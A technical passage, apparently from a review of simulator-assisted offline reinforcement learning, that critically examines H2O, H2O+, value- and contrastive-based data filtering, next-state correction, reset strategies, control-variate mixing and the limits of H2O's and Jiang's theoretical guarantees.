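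These results come from one robot, one log and one kind of simulator error. Doubled gravity affects every step, which leaves little difference between regions for the penalty to use. The penalty might contribute more if the simulator were wrong only on one slippery slope. The speed-dependent error used earlier to test the gap estimate would have suited this ablation better, but Niu and colleagues reported only gap estimates and Q-values for it, not returns for the reduced versions.

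### From a penalty to an anchor

H2O+ first appeared in 2023 and later at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025. Niu, Ji and colleagues criticized H2O for the excessive conservatism and lack of exploration mentioned earlier, for being tied to CQL's style of offline learning, and for using a complicated gap measure that depends on approximations. The H2O paper had already named a less conservative basis and a better gap measure as future work.

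The ablation gives some support for dropping the penalty, since H2O's return fell only slightly without it. The result is harder to reconcile with the complaint about excessive conservatism, because if the penalty had been limiting the policy on that task, removing it should have raised the return.

H2O+ starts by training a state-value function V(s) on the log. By default it uses the loss from implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that never asks for the value of an unlogged action. For a logged state and action, let y = Q(s, a) − V(s). Training minimizes the average of

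|τ − 1(y < 0)| · y²,

where 1(y < 0) is 1 if y is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ above 0.5, this loss charges V more for lying below a logged action's value than for lying above it. V therefore settles between the average value of the logged actions and the value of the best one. At the start of the ramp example, the logged average is 0.1 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.77, and with τ = 0.7 the loss gives 0.79.

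This function then serves as an anchor in the target for simulated transitions. Leaving out the entropy bonus, the mixed update is

target = r(s, a) + γ · [λ · V(s′) + (1 − λ) · Q(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the current policy's action in the simulated next state s′. At λ = 0, the target depends entirely on the policy's own Q-value, as in ordinary actor-critic training. At λ = 1, it uses only the value learned from the log. H2O+ multiplies the simulated Bellman error by the dynamics ratio, as H2O does. It no longer has to draw artificial next states, calculate a divergence or normalize gap weights.

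In the ramp example, the anchor has no effect, because each attempt ends with its reward and there is no next state to value. For a case where it matters, suppose the ramp leads to a landing that the robot still has to cross. The policy's Q-value on the landing is 0.9, learned from an optimistic simulator, and the log puts the landing at 0.5. If we ignore discounting and the classifiers miss the error, the ramp's value is

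0.5λ + 0.9(1 − λ) = 0.9 − 0.4λ

At λ = 0.1, which Niu, Ji and colleagues used in all their experiments, this is 0.86, so the policy still takes the ramp. The value falls below the detour's 0.8 only when λ is above 0.25.

Over a long run, a small λ has more effect than this suggests. If simulated transitions alone determined the Q-values, the mixed update would be equivalent to following the policy in the simulator and switching to the log's value with probability λ after each step. At λ = 0.1, the switch comes after 10 steps on average. Suppose every simulated step adds the same small error and V is exact. The errors then add up to

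error per step / (1 − γ(1 − λ))

With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times the one-step error at λ = 0, about 9 times at λ = 0.1, and equal to it at λ = 1. The anchor thus limits how far simulator errors can accumulate, but it also limits how far ahead the policy can use the simulator to improve on the log.

### Testing the anchor

Niu, Ji and colleagues varied λ on the task from H2O's ablation, with the same log and doubled gravity:

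| λ | Dynamics ratio | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 6,738 ± 444 |
| 0.1 | Yes | 6,861 ± 268 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 6,677 ± 252 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 6,563 ± 752 |
| 1 | Yes | 6,242 ± 68 |
| 0.1 | No | 5,579 ± 530 |

They conclude that the target doesn't need much information from the log's value function and that the method is insensitive to λ between 0 and 0.5. This insensitivity helps a developer who cannot test different settings in the real environment, but it also means the experiment provides little evidence that the anchor helps. Adding the anchor at λ = 0.1 raised the return by 123 points, well within the spread between runs. A full anchor lowered the return by about 500 points.

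Removing the ratio lowered the return by 1,282 points, close to the 1,211 that H2O lost without its penalty, and again left the return below CQL's. The agreement is encouraging, but it extends the finding only to a second algorithm, because the robot, the log and the simulator error were the same.

To check the claim about flexibility, they replaced the IQL loss with the loss of another offline method, SQL, and got comparable results on HalfCheetah with thighs half or twice the normal size in the simulator. Being able to swap in other offline methods is a practical advantage over H2O, whose penalty comes from CQL's objective.

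To examine exploration, the H2O+ paper compared the simulated data that H2O and H2O+ collected while training on two wheeled-robot tasks. H2O's data concentrated in a narrower high-value area, while H2O+'s data covered a broader one. This fits the paper's complaint about H2O, but the broader coverage could come from dropping the penalty, the new target or both. The comparison also doesn't establish that the simulator was accurate in the additional states.

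### Which simulators need a larger λ?

In the mixed update, a larger λ gives more weight to the log and less to what the policy learned in the simulator. This suggests using a larger λ when the simulator is less reliable, although Niu, Ji and colleagues suggest that a larger λ might be preferable when it is more reliable. With a perfect simulator, λ = 0 amounts to ordinary RL in the right environment, and the policy can find improvements that no one logged. Setting λ to 1 would limit it to looking one step beyond the logged behaviour. As the simulator gets worse, its errors accumulate faster, which strengthens the case for switching early to the log's value.

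Their advice has a partial justification. V learns only from logged states, and a badly wrong simulator may put the robot in states that never occur in reality, where V has to extrapolate. An accurate simulator keeps more of the next states within the log's range, which makes the anchor more reliable. But the policy's Q-values, which cover behaviour that the log doesn't, also become more reliable as the simulator improves, so a more reliable anchor doesn't by itself justify relying on it more.

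The λ experiment cannot settle the matter, because it used only one level of gravity. In another test, Niu, Ji and colleagues varied the gravity and kept the method's settings fixed:

| Gravity in the simulator | H2O | H2O+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times normal | 6,846 ± 572 | 7,165 ± 134 |
| 1.5 times | 6,483 ± 529 | 6,948 ± 258 |
| 2 times | 6,813 ± 289 | 6,861 ± 268 |
| 3 times | 6,171 ± 1,209 | 6,135 ± 811 |

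They state that H2O+ beats H2O at every gravity level, but at triple gravity its average was 36 points lower, effectively a tie. H2O+ led by 319 and 465 points at the two levels closest to normal gravity, but by only 48 at double gravity. That pattern fits a method that relies more on the simulator and puts most of the target's weight on the policy's own Q-values. It does not support raising λ for accurate simulators. A direct test would find the best of the five λ values at each gravity level.

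### What the change gives up in caution

H2O's value penalty is relative and often small, but it depends on the estimated gap, unlike the anchor in H2O+. H2O+ applies the same λ to a transition on an accurately simulated floor and to one on a badly simulated slope. The two still differ only in how much weight the dynamics ratio gives them.

The anchor lowers a target when the policy's Q-value is above the log's value, V, and raises it when the Q-value is below V, so it isn't a form of pessimism either. Suppose skilled drivers usually recovered from a patch of ice, so that V is 0.8 there, but the current policy recovers only 30% of the time. At λ = 0.1, the target for reaching the ice rises from 0.30 to 0.35. The increase reflects the drivers' skill, which the policy may not have.

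There is no guarantee in either direction for unfamiliar states. If a simulated transition leads to a state the log never reached, V(s′) is a network's extrapolation. If the ratio is also close to zero, hardly any data constrains the Q-value of the action that led there. H2O would at least push that value down when its classifiers estimate a large gap, but H2O+ has no term that does this.

H2O+ is safer than H2O in one respect. H2O's penalty and ratio both depend on the same two classifiers, so if the classifiers miss a simulator error, both can fail to correct it. The anchor in H2O+ depends on logged rewards and transitions, so it still pulls an inflated target towards the log's value when the classifiers detect no gap. On the landing, this lowered the ramp's value from 0.90 to 0.86. The protection is weak at the recommended setting and requires the log to cover the landing.

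The anchor may not help a robot that is already halfway up the ramp. Suppose that braking stops the robot in the simulator, but on the real slope it slides off the edge. The log may contain robots standing safely on the ramp, so V assigns a high and accurate value to the simulated next state, even though braking doesn't lead to that state in reality. Unless the error shows up in the ratio, H2O+ will favor braking even with a larger λ.

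## Choosing, correcting or only borrowing from simulated data

H2O and H2O+ keep the next state that the simulator produced, even when there is evidence that it is wrong, and change only how much it counts. Developers can instead discard doubtful transitions, correct the next state, choose more carefully where to simulate and with which simulator, or use the simulator only to reduce noise in estimates from the logged data.

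### Filtering by value

A penalty that follows the dynamics gap applies to every wrong next state, whether or not the error matters. Xu, Bai and colleagues demonstrate this problem in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering*, using a grid world where a program has to leave a room and reach a goal. At four positions, certain moves lead to different squares in the simulator and in reality, but the squares are worth about the same. DARC penalized these moves so heavily that its policy never left the room.

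Their own method, VGDF, compares values instead of states:

1. Train several models on real transitions to predict the next state.
2. For each simulated transition, let every model predict where the same action would have led in reality, and use the Q-network to value each predicted state.
3. Fit a normal distribution to these values and calculate how likely the value of the simulator's next state is under it.
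4. Keep the quarter of the simulated batch with the highest likelihoods, and train on it together with the real transitions.

The detour ends on different sides of the goal in the simulator and in reality. DARC penalizes it, but VGDF can keep it because both positions have the same value.

Two states with the same value can be unequally dangerous. For example, stopping short of the goal and tipping over the edge might both earn 0. A developer who cares about the difference has to include it in the reward.

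The values also come from a Q-network that learns partly from the simulator. Suppose the simulated robot reaches the top of the slope while the real one gets stuck halfway. If simulated robots always reach the top from the halfway point, the Q-network may assign both places a value of 0.9. The filter then keeps the inaccurate transition because the simulator is also wrong about what happens after the halfway point.

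When outcomes are random, the filter can discard accurate simulations of rare accidents. Suppose one crossing in 20 ends in a fall, both in the simulator and in reality. Most of the models' predictions have a high value, so a simulated fall gets a very low likelihood and the filter removes it from the batch. The remaining simulated crossings make the route look safer than it is.

Like H2O's gap weights, the filter is relative, so it keeps a quarter of the batch whether the simulator is perfect or wrong everywhere. Xu and colleagues chose a fixed share because the scale of the values differs between tasks and changes during training, which makes an absolute threshold hard to set. In their tests, the method worked well with any share up to about half.

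In tests on eight tasks with restricted joints or resized limbs, VGDF used a million simulated steps and 100,000 fresh real ones. On four tasks it matched or beat a policy trained on a million real steps. Training on all the simulated data without a filter worked exceptionally well for the restricted joints and failed only for the resized limbs, so filtering seems to help mainly when the simulator is badly wrong. On two of the eight tasks, training in the simulator and then fine-tuning on the real steps beat VGDF.

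A comparison of VGDF with H2O used a fixed log from the environment with the wrong dynamics and 100,000 new steps in the right one, which reverses H2O's usual setting. VGDF had the higher return on four of six tasks. Its largest lead was on a Hopper with short feet (3,060 against 868), while H2O led on a HalfCheetah with a damaged back thigh (5,761 against 4,834). This version of VGDF also imitated logged actions, so the filter may not be the only reason for its higher returns.

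### Filtering without predicting the next state

VGDF needs models that predict real next states well, and these are difficult to learn from a small log. IGDF, the method of *Contrastive Representation for Data Filtering in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), replaces them with contrastive learning. A network learns to give a real state-action pair a high score when it is combined with its real next state, and a low score when it is combined with next states from the inaccurate source, called negative samples. IGDF then keeps the highest-scoring transitions from the inaccurate source.

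The experiments used two fixed logs: an inaccurate one from robots with a different body mass or noise in their joints, and an accurate one that was a tenth of the standard log. Over 18 tasks, IGDF had the highest total score of the methods tested. It stayed within 12% of the best score that any competing method reached with the full accurate log. The paper's explanation is that classifiers underfit when real data is scarce, while the many negative samples make the contrastive estimate more precise. Total scores are only indirect evidence for this.

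CompFlow filters simulated data by its estimate of the Wasserstein distance. Neither that distance nor IGDF's score accounts for the value of a wrong next state, so both filters can discard transitions that VGDF keeps because their errors are harmless.

### Correcting the next state

If the simulated robot always ends up a centimetre short, a filter can only keep or discard the wrong position. HyMOPO, which Linial and colleagues built as a test method for their benchmark, learns to add the missing centimetre:

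predicted next state = simulator's next state + f(s, a)

To train f, HyMOPO runs every logged state and action through the simulator and compares the result with the logged next state. Learning f may take less data than learning the dynamics from scratch, because the simulator already captures most of the dynamics. Linial and colleagues note that in the worst case, where the simulator is completely wrong, learning the correction is about as hard as learning the dynamics directly.

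Correction helps in two cases where a reward penalty failed. It can remove a steady sideways push on a walking robot, and it can raise the value of a detour that the simulator underrates.

HyMOPO trains several correction networks that each predict an average correction and a spread. It starts short simulated runs from randomly chosen logged states and, at each step, draws the correction from one of the networks. As in MOPO, it subtracts λ times the largest predicted spread from the reward, then trains the policy on the log and the corrected runs.

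All the published HyMOPO results use the HalfCheetah robot, for which Linial and colleagues set λ to 0, switching off the penalty. They used MOPO's settings, arguing that a developer who does not know the errors in advance could not search for the settings that work best in reality. The results therefore test the correction and the five-step runs, but not the uncertainty penalty.

An added correction works less well when outcomes are random. Suppose a robot that fails on the ramp ends up 5 metres from the goal. The average distance from the goal is then 0.5 metres in the simulator and 2.5 metres in reality, so f learns to add 2 metres. This turns a simulated success into a robot standing 2 metres short of the goal, which never happens in either environment. The predicted spread adds a range of positions around that point, but does not reproduce the two real outcomes, at the goal and 5 metres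 from it. The problem does not arise with MuJoCo's robots because they are deterministic.

### Choosing where to start

A simulated run normally begins at the task's starting state, so errors have already accumulated by the time the robot reaches the later states in the log. Resetting the simulator to a logged state avoids this. HyMOPO always resets this way, while SR2, from *State Revisit and Re-explore* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025), learns when to reset.

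SR2 sorts the logged state-action pairs by reward and draws one at random. A second policy, the meta-policy, decides whether to reset the simulator to that pair's state. Its inputs are the pair's place in the ranking, the previous draw and decision, and the latest relative change in the Q-value. H2O then learns from the resulting runs. The meta-policy's reward is the increase in the learned Q-value of the drawn pair. This reward is questionable because a Q-value can also rise when the simulator is too optimistic.

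Chen, Xie and colleagues changed the gravity, friction, joints or limbs of two simulated robots. These are the average returns for each log, calculated from their individual results because the averages they print differ slightly:

| Log | H2O, 1 million steps | SR2, 1 million steps | SR2, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, replay of early training | 6,495 | 7,049 | 7,224 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre | 6,850 | 7,314 | 7,640 |
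| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 5,428 | 5,422 | 7,822 |
| Walker2d, replay of early training | 2,801 | 4,264 | 4,368 |

At equal training length, SR2 improved on H2O with three of the four logs, most of all on Walker2d. With the mixed log, the two were level after a million steps. SR2 did better only after three million steps, and because there is no H2O run of that length, the large gain may come from longer training.

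An ablation suggests that resetting matters more than deciding when to reset. On HalfCheetah with reduced friction, H2O's return was 5,928. Resetting to random logged states raised it to 7,098, and adding the trained meta-policy raised it to 7,315 (standard deviation 685 across runs). On a second task, with noisy joints, random resets accounted for 283 of the 402 points gained.

Chen, Xie and colleagues also measured the share of sampled transitions that H2O's transition classifier rated as more likely real than simulated. The share was higher for SR2, which they take as a sign that its data is closer to reality. But the classifier's ratings also depend on how common a state is in the log, so runs that start at logged states would get higher ratings even if the simulator were just as wrong there.

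### Choosing which simulator to run

A developer may have both a crude simulator that needs little computation and a detailed one that needs more. Sifaou and Simeone base the choice between them on how much can be learned from each per unit of computation.

Their method draws several random halves of the log and trains one policy on each with CQL. In every later round, it chooses a simulator, collects new runs and improves the policies with H2O. It also tracks the probability that each policy is the best. After each round, it multiplies each policy's probability by exp(−loss), where the loss is the policy's H2O objective on the new data, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

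The method uses entropy to measure its uncertainty about which policy is best. When three policies are equally likely, the entropy is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats. Suppose a crude simulator costs 1 unit and is expected to reduce the entropy by 0.2 nats, while a detailed one costs 5 units and is expected to reduce it by 0.6. The expected reduction per unit of cost is 0.2 nats for the crude simulator and 0.12 for the detailed one, so the method runs the crude one. If the highest expected reduction per unit of cost falls below 1 divided by the square root of the remaining budget, which is 0.1 when 100 units remain, the method runs the most detailed simulator regardless.

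The method therefore tends to start with crude simulation and end with detailed simulation. Sifaou and Simeone tested it on HalfCheetah with simulators at 2.75, 2 and 1.25 times normal gravity and a log of 250,000 transitions. The method had the highest return at every budget. Dividing the budget equally among the simulators and moving from crude to detailed came close when the budget was large but did much worse when it was small. Using one simulator throughout was clearly worse, even if it was the most accurate one.

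The weak point is the meaning of "best", because a low H2O loss on simulated data indicates that a policy's Q-values are consistent with that simulator and with the log, not that the policy will earn a high return in reality. The method may quickly learn which policy suits a crude simulator without learning which one will work on the robot.

### Borrowing only what reduces noise

Hemo and colleagues' method, CV-Qmix, aims for the same Q-values as training on real data alone and uses the simulator only to make the estimates less noisy. It relies on control variates, a statistical technique that corrects a noisy estimate using a related quantity whose average is known.

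For example, suppose a robot starts near the goal half the time and far from it the other half:

| Start | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Far | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The real average is 0.6, but suppose 7 of the 10 logged attempts happen to start near the goal, so the log's expected success rate is 0.68. The simulator averages 0.78 over many runs from the same ten starts and 0.70 over many ordinary starts. The logged starts therefore raise the success rate by 0.08, and subtracting this from 0.68 gives 0.60. The simulator overestimates both averages by 0.1, so its error cancels when we take their difference.

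CV-Qmix applies this idea to the squared Bellman error:

loss = average over the log of [δ_real² − λ · δ_sim²] + λ · average over simulated transitions of [w(s, a) · δ_sim²]

Here δ_real is the Bellman error with the real next state, and δ_sim is the error with the simulator's next state. The weight w(s, a) is the density ratio, which is how often a state-action pair occurs in the real data divided by how often it occurs in the simulated data. If w is correct, the two simulator terms cancel on average, so the expected gradient is the same as with real data alone, for any λ and any simulator.

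The first simulator term requires resetting the simulator to each logged state and applying the logged action. This does not work directly if the log omits part of the state, such as the load a robot was carrying.

Unlike the dynamics ratio, w does not involve the next state. It can stay finite even when both environments are deterministic and always disagree.

### How much noise it removes

Let b be the gradient expected at a state-action pair under the real dynamics, and b̃ the same under the simulator's dynamics. With n logged transitions, N simulated ones and K simulated next states for each logged pair, Hemo and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient is

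(1/n) · [Var(b − λb̃) + real noise + λ² · simulator noise/K] + (λ²/N) · weighting noise

The noise in the real data comes from chance in the logged outcomes, and no simulator can reduce it. In the example, the method corrects for having too many near starts but not for the robot's good or bad luck in those ten attempts.

The simulator can reduce only the part of the variance that depends on which pairs happen to be in the log. With unlimited simulation and the best λ, this part falls from Var(b) to (1 − ρ²) · Var(b), where ρ is the correlation between b and b̃. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of this part, while a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9%. A poor simulator makes the method less useful but does not bias it, and at the best λ the variance is never higher than with real data alone.

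The implementation differs from this ideal. A classifier estimates w, and the algorithm leaves out the simulator terms wherever w is 3 or more, which does not introduce bias. It chooses λ from the covariance of the squared errors instead of the gradients, which takes less computation. It also replaces a negative total loss with zero. Errors in w and the replacement of negative losses can both change the expected gradient, so the proof doesn't fully cover the code used in the experiments.

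### Tests of the control-variate method

Hemo and colleagues first used CV-Qmix to estimate the value of a fixed policy for a simulated humanoid, with gravity tilted and weakened in one of the two environments. Its estimates were more accurate than those from real data alone at every data size. With the least real data, mixing the data from both environments was more accurate still. Beyond about 2,000 real samples, CV-Qmix was more accurate than mixing and kept improving.

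They then compared CV-Qmix with PAR and VGDF by fine-tuning simulator-trained policies on new real trials, with five runs per method. They published learning curves but no table of returns. With small and medium gaps, the methods performed similarly. The large gap for Ant, a four-legged robot, combined gravity tilted by 30 degrees, 2.5 times the real floor friction and several smaller changes. CV-Qmix clearly beat all the other methods in that test. With the large gap on Walker2d, CV-Qmix and VGDF were jointly best, while PAR and simple mixing deteriorated.

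Their explanation is that PAR's penalty on the reward leaves the wrong next state in the Bellman target, whereas VGDF removes the error but discards too much data. The average values of λ during training support part of this account:

| Gap | λ on Ant | λ on Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Medium | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Large | 0.08 | 0.25 |

If the real and simulated errors vary by similar amounts, λ is roughly their correlation, and λ² is the share of the reducible variance that the method removes. That share is about 20% for the smallest gap on Walker2d and less than 1% for the largest gap on Ant. In the Ant case, CV-Qmix therefore learned its Q-values almost entirely from real data, and it probably beat PAR by avoiding the simulator's errors.

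Lower variance can hardly explain why it also beat training on real data alone in that case. Another reason may be that, according to the listed settings, CV-Qmix, PAR and VGDF updated the Q-network five times per real step, while the real-only method updated it once. In a separate test with growing simulator errors, simple mixing eventually lowered the return, while CV-Qmix still did about as well as training on real data alone.

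The offline test did not include PAR or VGDF. Hemo and colleagues trained a policy in the simulator and used it to collect both real and simulated data. They allowed for up to 2,000 real and 100,000 simulated transitions for Hopper, and ten times as many of each for a robot arm that strikes a puck. With CQL as the learning algorithm, CV-Qmix beat simple mixing and real data alone on both tasks, over ten runs. Its results also varied less on Hopper, which matters when nobody can run real-world tests to decide when to stop training.

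This setup favours the method, because a single policy collected both datasets, so the same state-action pairs are likely to appear in each. If human drivers produced the log and a different policy ran in the simulator, the overlap could be small, and the method would have to drop or down-weight much of the simulated data. The simulator error in the puck task was also mild, with damping of 0.24 instead of 0.2.

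### Where the log is empty

Suppose nobody has tried the ramp in reality, and the simulator gives it a success rate of 0.9. An algorithm can lower the ramp's value as a precaution, ignore the simulated attempts and leave the value to the network's extrapolation, or use the simulated attempts as if they were real.

| Method | Simulated attempts on the untried ramp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VGDF | Usually discarded if the models disagree | Neglect, sometimes trust |
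| IGDF | Kept or discarded on an extrapolated score | Neglect or trust |
| HyMOPO without its penalty | Used with an extrapolated correction | Trust |
| HyMOPO with its penalty | The same, with a lower reward if the predicted spread is large | Caution, if the spread is large |
| SR2 and multi-fidelity training | Passed on to H2O | Depends on H2O's classifiers |
| CV-Qmix | Given a weight of zero | Neglect |

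Whether VGDF keeps a simulated transition depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose the models' values have a standard deviation of 0.05 for a well-logged action and 0.3 for the untried ramp. The likelihood is about 8 for a well-logged transition whose value matches exactly, 1.3 for a ramp transition that is off by 0.1, and practically zero for a well-logged one that is off by 0.4. The ramp transition therefore ranks between the two well-logged ones. If well-logged transitions with closely matching values fill less than a quarter of the batch, VGDF may keep the ramp attempts at full weight.

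Neglect is less dangerous in VGDF's original setting than with a fixed log, because the 100,000 new real steps collected during training can correct an overestimate of the ramp's value.

HyMOPO starts its simulated runs from logged states and stops them after five steps, so it uses the simulated ramp only if the ramp is close to something in the log. SR2 also starts some runs at logged states but cannot reset to an unrecorded ramp. Multi-fidelity training may switch to a better simulator, but it uses the disagreement between its policies only to decide whether to switch, not to lower a value.

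CV-Qmix ignores the simulated ramp even if the simulator models it accurately, so it can also miss a good route that nobody has logged. Any caution in its offline version comes from CQL, which Hemo and colleagues apply separately to the real and the simulated data. At states that appear only in the simulated data, CQL raises the values of the actions in that data, whether or not the simulator is accurate there.

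A log that covers the ramp gives these methods data on what happens when a robot is already halfway up. If the log shows that a braking robot slides, HyMOPO can add the slide to simulated braking and extend it to similar speeds and positions. SR2 can start simulated runs from the middle of the ramp to train the policy to recover. But in those runs the robot still stops when it brakes, so unless H2O's ratio or penalty detects the error, the extra training reinforces the wrong response.

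## What the mathematical guarantees cover

Niu and colleagues prove two theorems about when H2O's learned values lie below the true ones. They conclude that H2O underestimates the value of states with a large dynamics gap, which "allows for safe policy learning". But the theorems cover only low valuation, the narrowest of the three kinds of caution. The theorems don't compare one action with another, so they can't establish that the policy avoids a badly simulated region or behaves safely inside it.

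### H2O's two theorems

The first theorem assumes an ideal log with no sampling error. For a given policy, the value that H2O learns for a state s is at most the true value if

sum over actions of ω(s, a) > sum over actions of d_data(s, a) · ζ(s, a)

The left side is the state's share of the total dynamics gap. The right side is its share of the log, enlarged by factors ζ that are never below 1:

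ζ(s, a) = [d_data(s) · m(s) + d_policy(s)] / [d_data(s) · π_log(a | s)/π(a | s) + d_policy(s)]

Here π_log(a | s) is the frequency of action a in state s in the log, and m(s) is the largest value of π_log/π among the actions in that state. If the policy's action probabilities match the log's frequencies, every ζ is 1, and the only requirement is that the state's share of the gap be larger than its share of the log.

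The threshold rises quickly as the policy moves away from the log. Suppose a state makes up 10% of the log and 10% of the simulated transitions, and the log splits evenly between two actions:

| Policy's probability of the first action | Gap weight the state needs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 1.74 |

All gap weights sum to one, so no state can reach the threshold of 1.74. At states where the log contains several actions, the theorem may therefore not cover a policy that has almost settled on one of them. Niu and colleagues consider this reasonable, because the values of actions that the policy rarely takes don't have to be pessimistic. But a single rarely taken action raises the threshold for the whole state, including for the action the policy does take. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so H2O may still underestimate the value of such a state.

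In the ramp example, the robot makes a choice in only one state. All the gap weight and all the logged data are in that state, so the threshold is at least 1 and the theorem never applies, even though H2O picks the right route.

The second theorem allows for sampling error, which adds this term to the threshold:

γ · C · R_max · [d_data(s) · m(s) + d_policy(s)] / [β · (1 − γ) · √n(s, a)]

R_max is the largest possible reward, n(s, a) is the number of logged transitions for the pair, and C is a constant that depends on how certain the guarantee should be. For example, a state might have a single action that accounts for 10,000 of a million logged transitions and 1% of the simulated ones. With γ = 0.99 and both C and R_max set to 1, the added term is 0.02 at β = 1 but 1.98 at β = 0.01, which again exceeds the largest gap weight a state can have. Niu and colleagues advise a reasonably large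 β for this reason, but they used 0.01 in most of their simulated tasks.

If a state is missing from the log, its log share is zero, so any positive gap weight is enough for the first theorem. The second theorem gives no guarantee for that state, because n is zero and the threshold is infinite.

### The assumptions behind them

Both theorems assume a table with a separate value for each state-action pair. Niu and colleagues note that developers can divide a continuous space into cells, though the table may become very large. The theorems also use the approximated objective, in which the ω-weighted average replaces the soft maximum. H2O's actual penalty depends on Q-values as well as gaps, so the condition for the algorithm used in practice would have to involve more than the gap weight.

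For the second theorem, Niu and colleagues also assume that rewards depend only on the state and action, and that transition frequencies in the log approach the real probabilities at the usual rate as n grows. Finally, they assume that H2O estimates the dynamics ratio accurately. They list this assumption only for the second theorem, but the first needs it too. Its proof combines logged and simulated transitions into one Bellman equation under the real dynamics, which is possible only if the ratio is correct.

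This assumption is doubtful where the log has no data, because the classifiers can only extrapolate there. Suppose they miss the simulator's error on an untried ramp but give the ramp a tiny positive gap weight. A state on the ramp then meets the first theorem's condition, because the threshold there is zero, yet H2O's value estimate stays close to the simulator's inflated one. States missing from the log meet the condition most easily, even though the assumption is least credible there.

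The assumption also fails in states that the logged data covers well, because H2O caps the ratio at 1. The algorithm therefore uses a different target from the one in the proof.

### A gap in the proof

Even if every assumption holds, the first theorem doesn't follow. Training applies the reward adjustment at every step, so the value that H2O finally learns is

learned value of s = true value of s − β · (expected discounted sum of adjustments at s and at all later states)

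The later states are those the policy reaches under the real dynamics. An adjustment is positive where H2O penalizes and negative where it boosts.

The theorem's condition makes the adjustment at s positive, but the sum of the adjustments at s and later states can still be negative. This happens if H2O boosts the later states enough to outweigh the penalty at s. Niu and colleagues infer that the sum is positive because the operator that adds up the later adjustments is positive semi-definite, but that property doesn't support the inference.

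A two-state example, which is not in their paper, shows this happening. A robot stands in a doorway with a sticky door. At each step it stays stuck with probability 0.1 in reality and 0.5 in the simulator, and otherwise it enters a room where it remains forever. There is one action in each state, and γ is 0.9. The doorway has a gap of 0.51 nats and the room has none, so the doorway holds practically all the gap weight. For the simulated shares, we count visits from the doorway onwards, with later visits discounted:

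| State | Gap weight | Share of the log | Share of simulated visits | Adjustment per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | penalty of 2.10β |
| Room | 0 | 0.8 | 0.82 | boost of 0.49β |

With only one action, ζ is 1, and the doorway meets the condition easily, since 1 is greater than 0.2. But the robot soon enters the room and collects the boost at every step from then on, which adds up to 0.49β/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 4.9β. Let x be the total amount by which H2O lowers the doorway's value. Then

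x = 2.10β + 0.9 · (0.1 · x − 0.9 · 4.9β),

which gives x ≈ −2.1β. H2O therefore overestimates the doorway by about 2.1β, where the theorem promises an underestimate. The rewards don't enter the calculation, and the exact shares hardly matter. With the same log, H2O overestimates the doorway whenever the simulator spends more than about 2% of its visits there.

At β = 0.01 the overestimate is only 0.02, but any underestimate the theorem guarantees would be equally small, because both are proportional to β. The pattern is also common in practice. For example, the value of a route that briefly crosses a badly simulated slope and then follows a long, familiar corridor can be overestimated.

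To be correct, the claim must require the whole discounted sum to be positive, which means that the average adjustment over the states the policy will really visit from s onwards is a penalty. From the doorway, the room receives 89% of the discounted visits, so the average is a boost of 0.21β. The condition would hold if no later state received a boost, but H2O always boosts some pairs unless all its adjustments are zero.

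Another repair doesn't require knowing the later states. No boost exceeds β per step, so later boosts can't outweigh a penalty at s larger than βγ/(1 − γ). This threshold is 9β in this example and 99β at γ = 0.99, far more than the doorway's 2.1β.

The second theorem has the same gap. It also counts only the logged transitions at s, although sampling errors at later states affect the value of s as well.

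### When the simulator is wrong in only a few places

Stronger guarantees exist, but they require new real trials or limits on how the simulator can be wrong. In *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, Jiang (2018) studied a simulator that is wrong at only a few state-action pairs, when the learner doesn't know which ones.

Jiang proves that a simulator with only one error may not save the robot any real-world attempts. In one example, a wall has 1,000 blocks, one of which is really a gate with a reward behind it, but the simulator shows a solid wall. The robot still has to try the blocks one by one, which takes about 500 attempts on average. A longer wall takes more attempts, even though the simulator still has only one error. A simulator that shows a gate in the wrong place doesn't help either, because once the robot tries that gate and the mistake is corrected, the simulator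 shows a solid wall.

To exclude such cases, Jiang requires the simulator to stay optimistic. Whichever of its errors we correct, the best policy in the simulator must still appear at least as good as the best real policy actually is. The following procedure then works:

1. Compute the simulator's best policy and run it in the real environment.
2. Stop if the real return is close enough to the simulator's prediction.
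3. Otherwise, keep running the policy until some state-action pair has enough real transitions.
4. Replace the simulator's transitions at that pair with the observed frequencies, and start again.

The number of real runs is on the order of k²H⁴/ε³, where k is the number of wrong pairs, H is the number of steps per run, ε is the permitted loss, and total rewards lie between 0 and 1. The size of the environment doesn't appear in this formula.

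Developers often can't edit a simulator, so Jiang gives a second procedure that penalizes errors instead of repairing them. It ends the simulated run whenever the policy reaches a state-action pair that real data has shown to be wrong. Rewards are never negative, so this gives the pair the lowest possible future value. Unlike H2O's penalty, this one doesn't shrink when the simulator is also wrong elsewhere. The number of real runs required falls to the order of k²H²/ε³. For one error, ten steps and a permitted loss of 0.1, the first procedure needs about 10 million runs and the second about 100,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. Neither number is practical.

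The penalty can rule out a route that works in reality. Suppose the real gate leads to the reward after a short walk, but the simulator wrongly moves the robot straight to the reward as soon as it passes through. Penalizing this error rules out the route through the gate and reduces the guaranteed return to zero, whereas correcting the error would keep the route available.

A simulator that is wrong in only a few places must also be almost perfect everywhere else. In the repair procedure, a state-action pair counts as wrong if the simulator assigns more than ε/(10H²) of the probability to the wrong next states, which is 0.0001 in the example above. By this standard, HalfCheetah with doubled gravity would be wrong nearly everywhere. Jiang calls the assumption of few errors a major limitation, and relaxes it somewhat by counting only errors that change the expected value of the next state.

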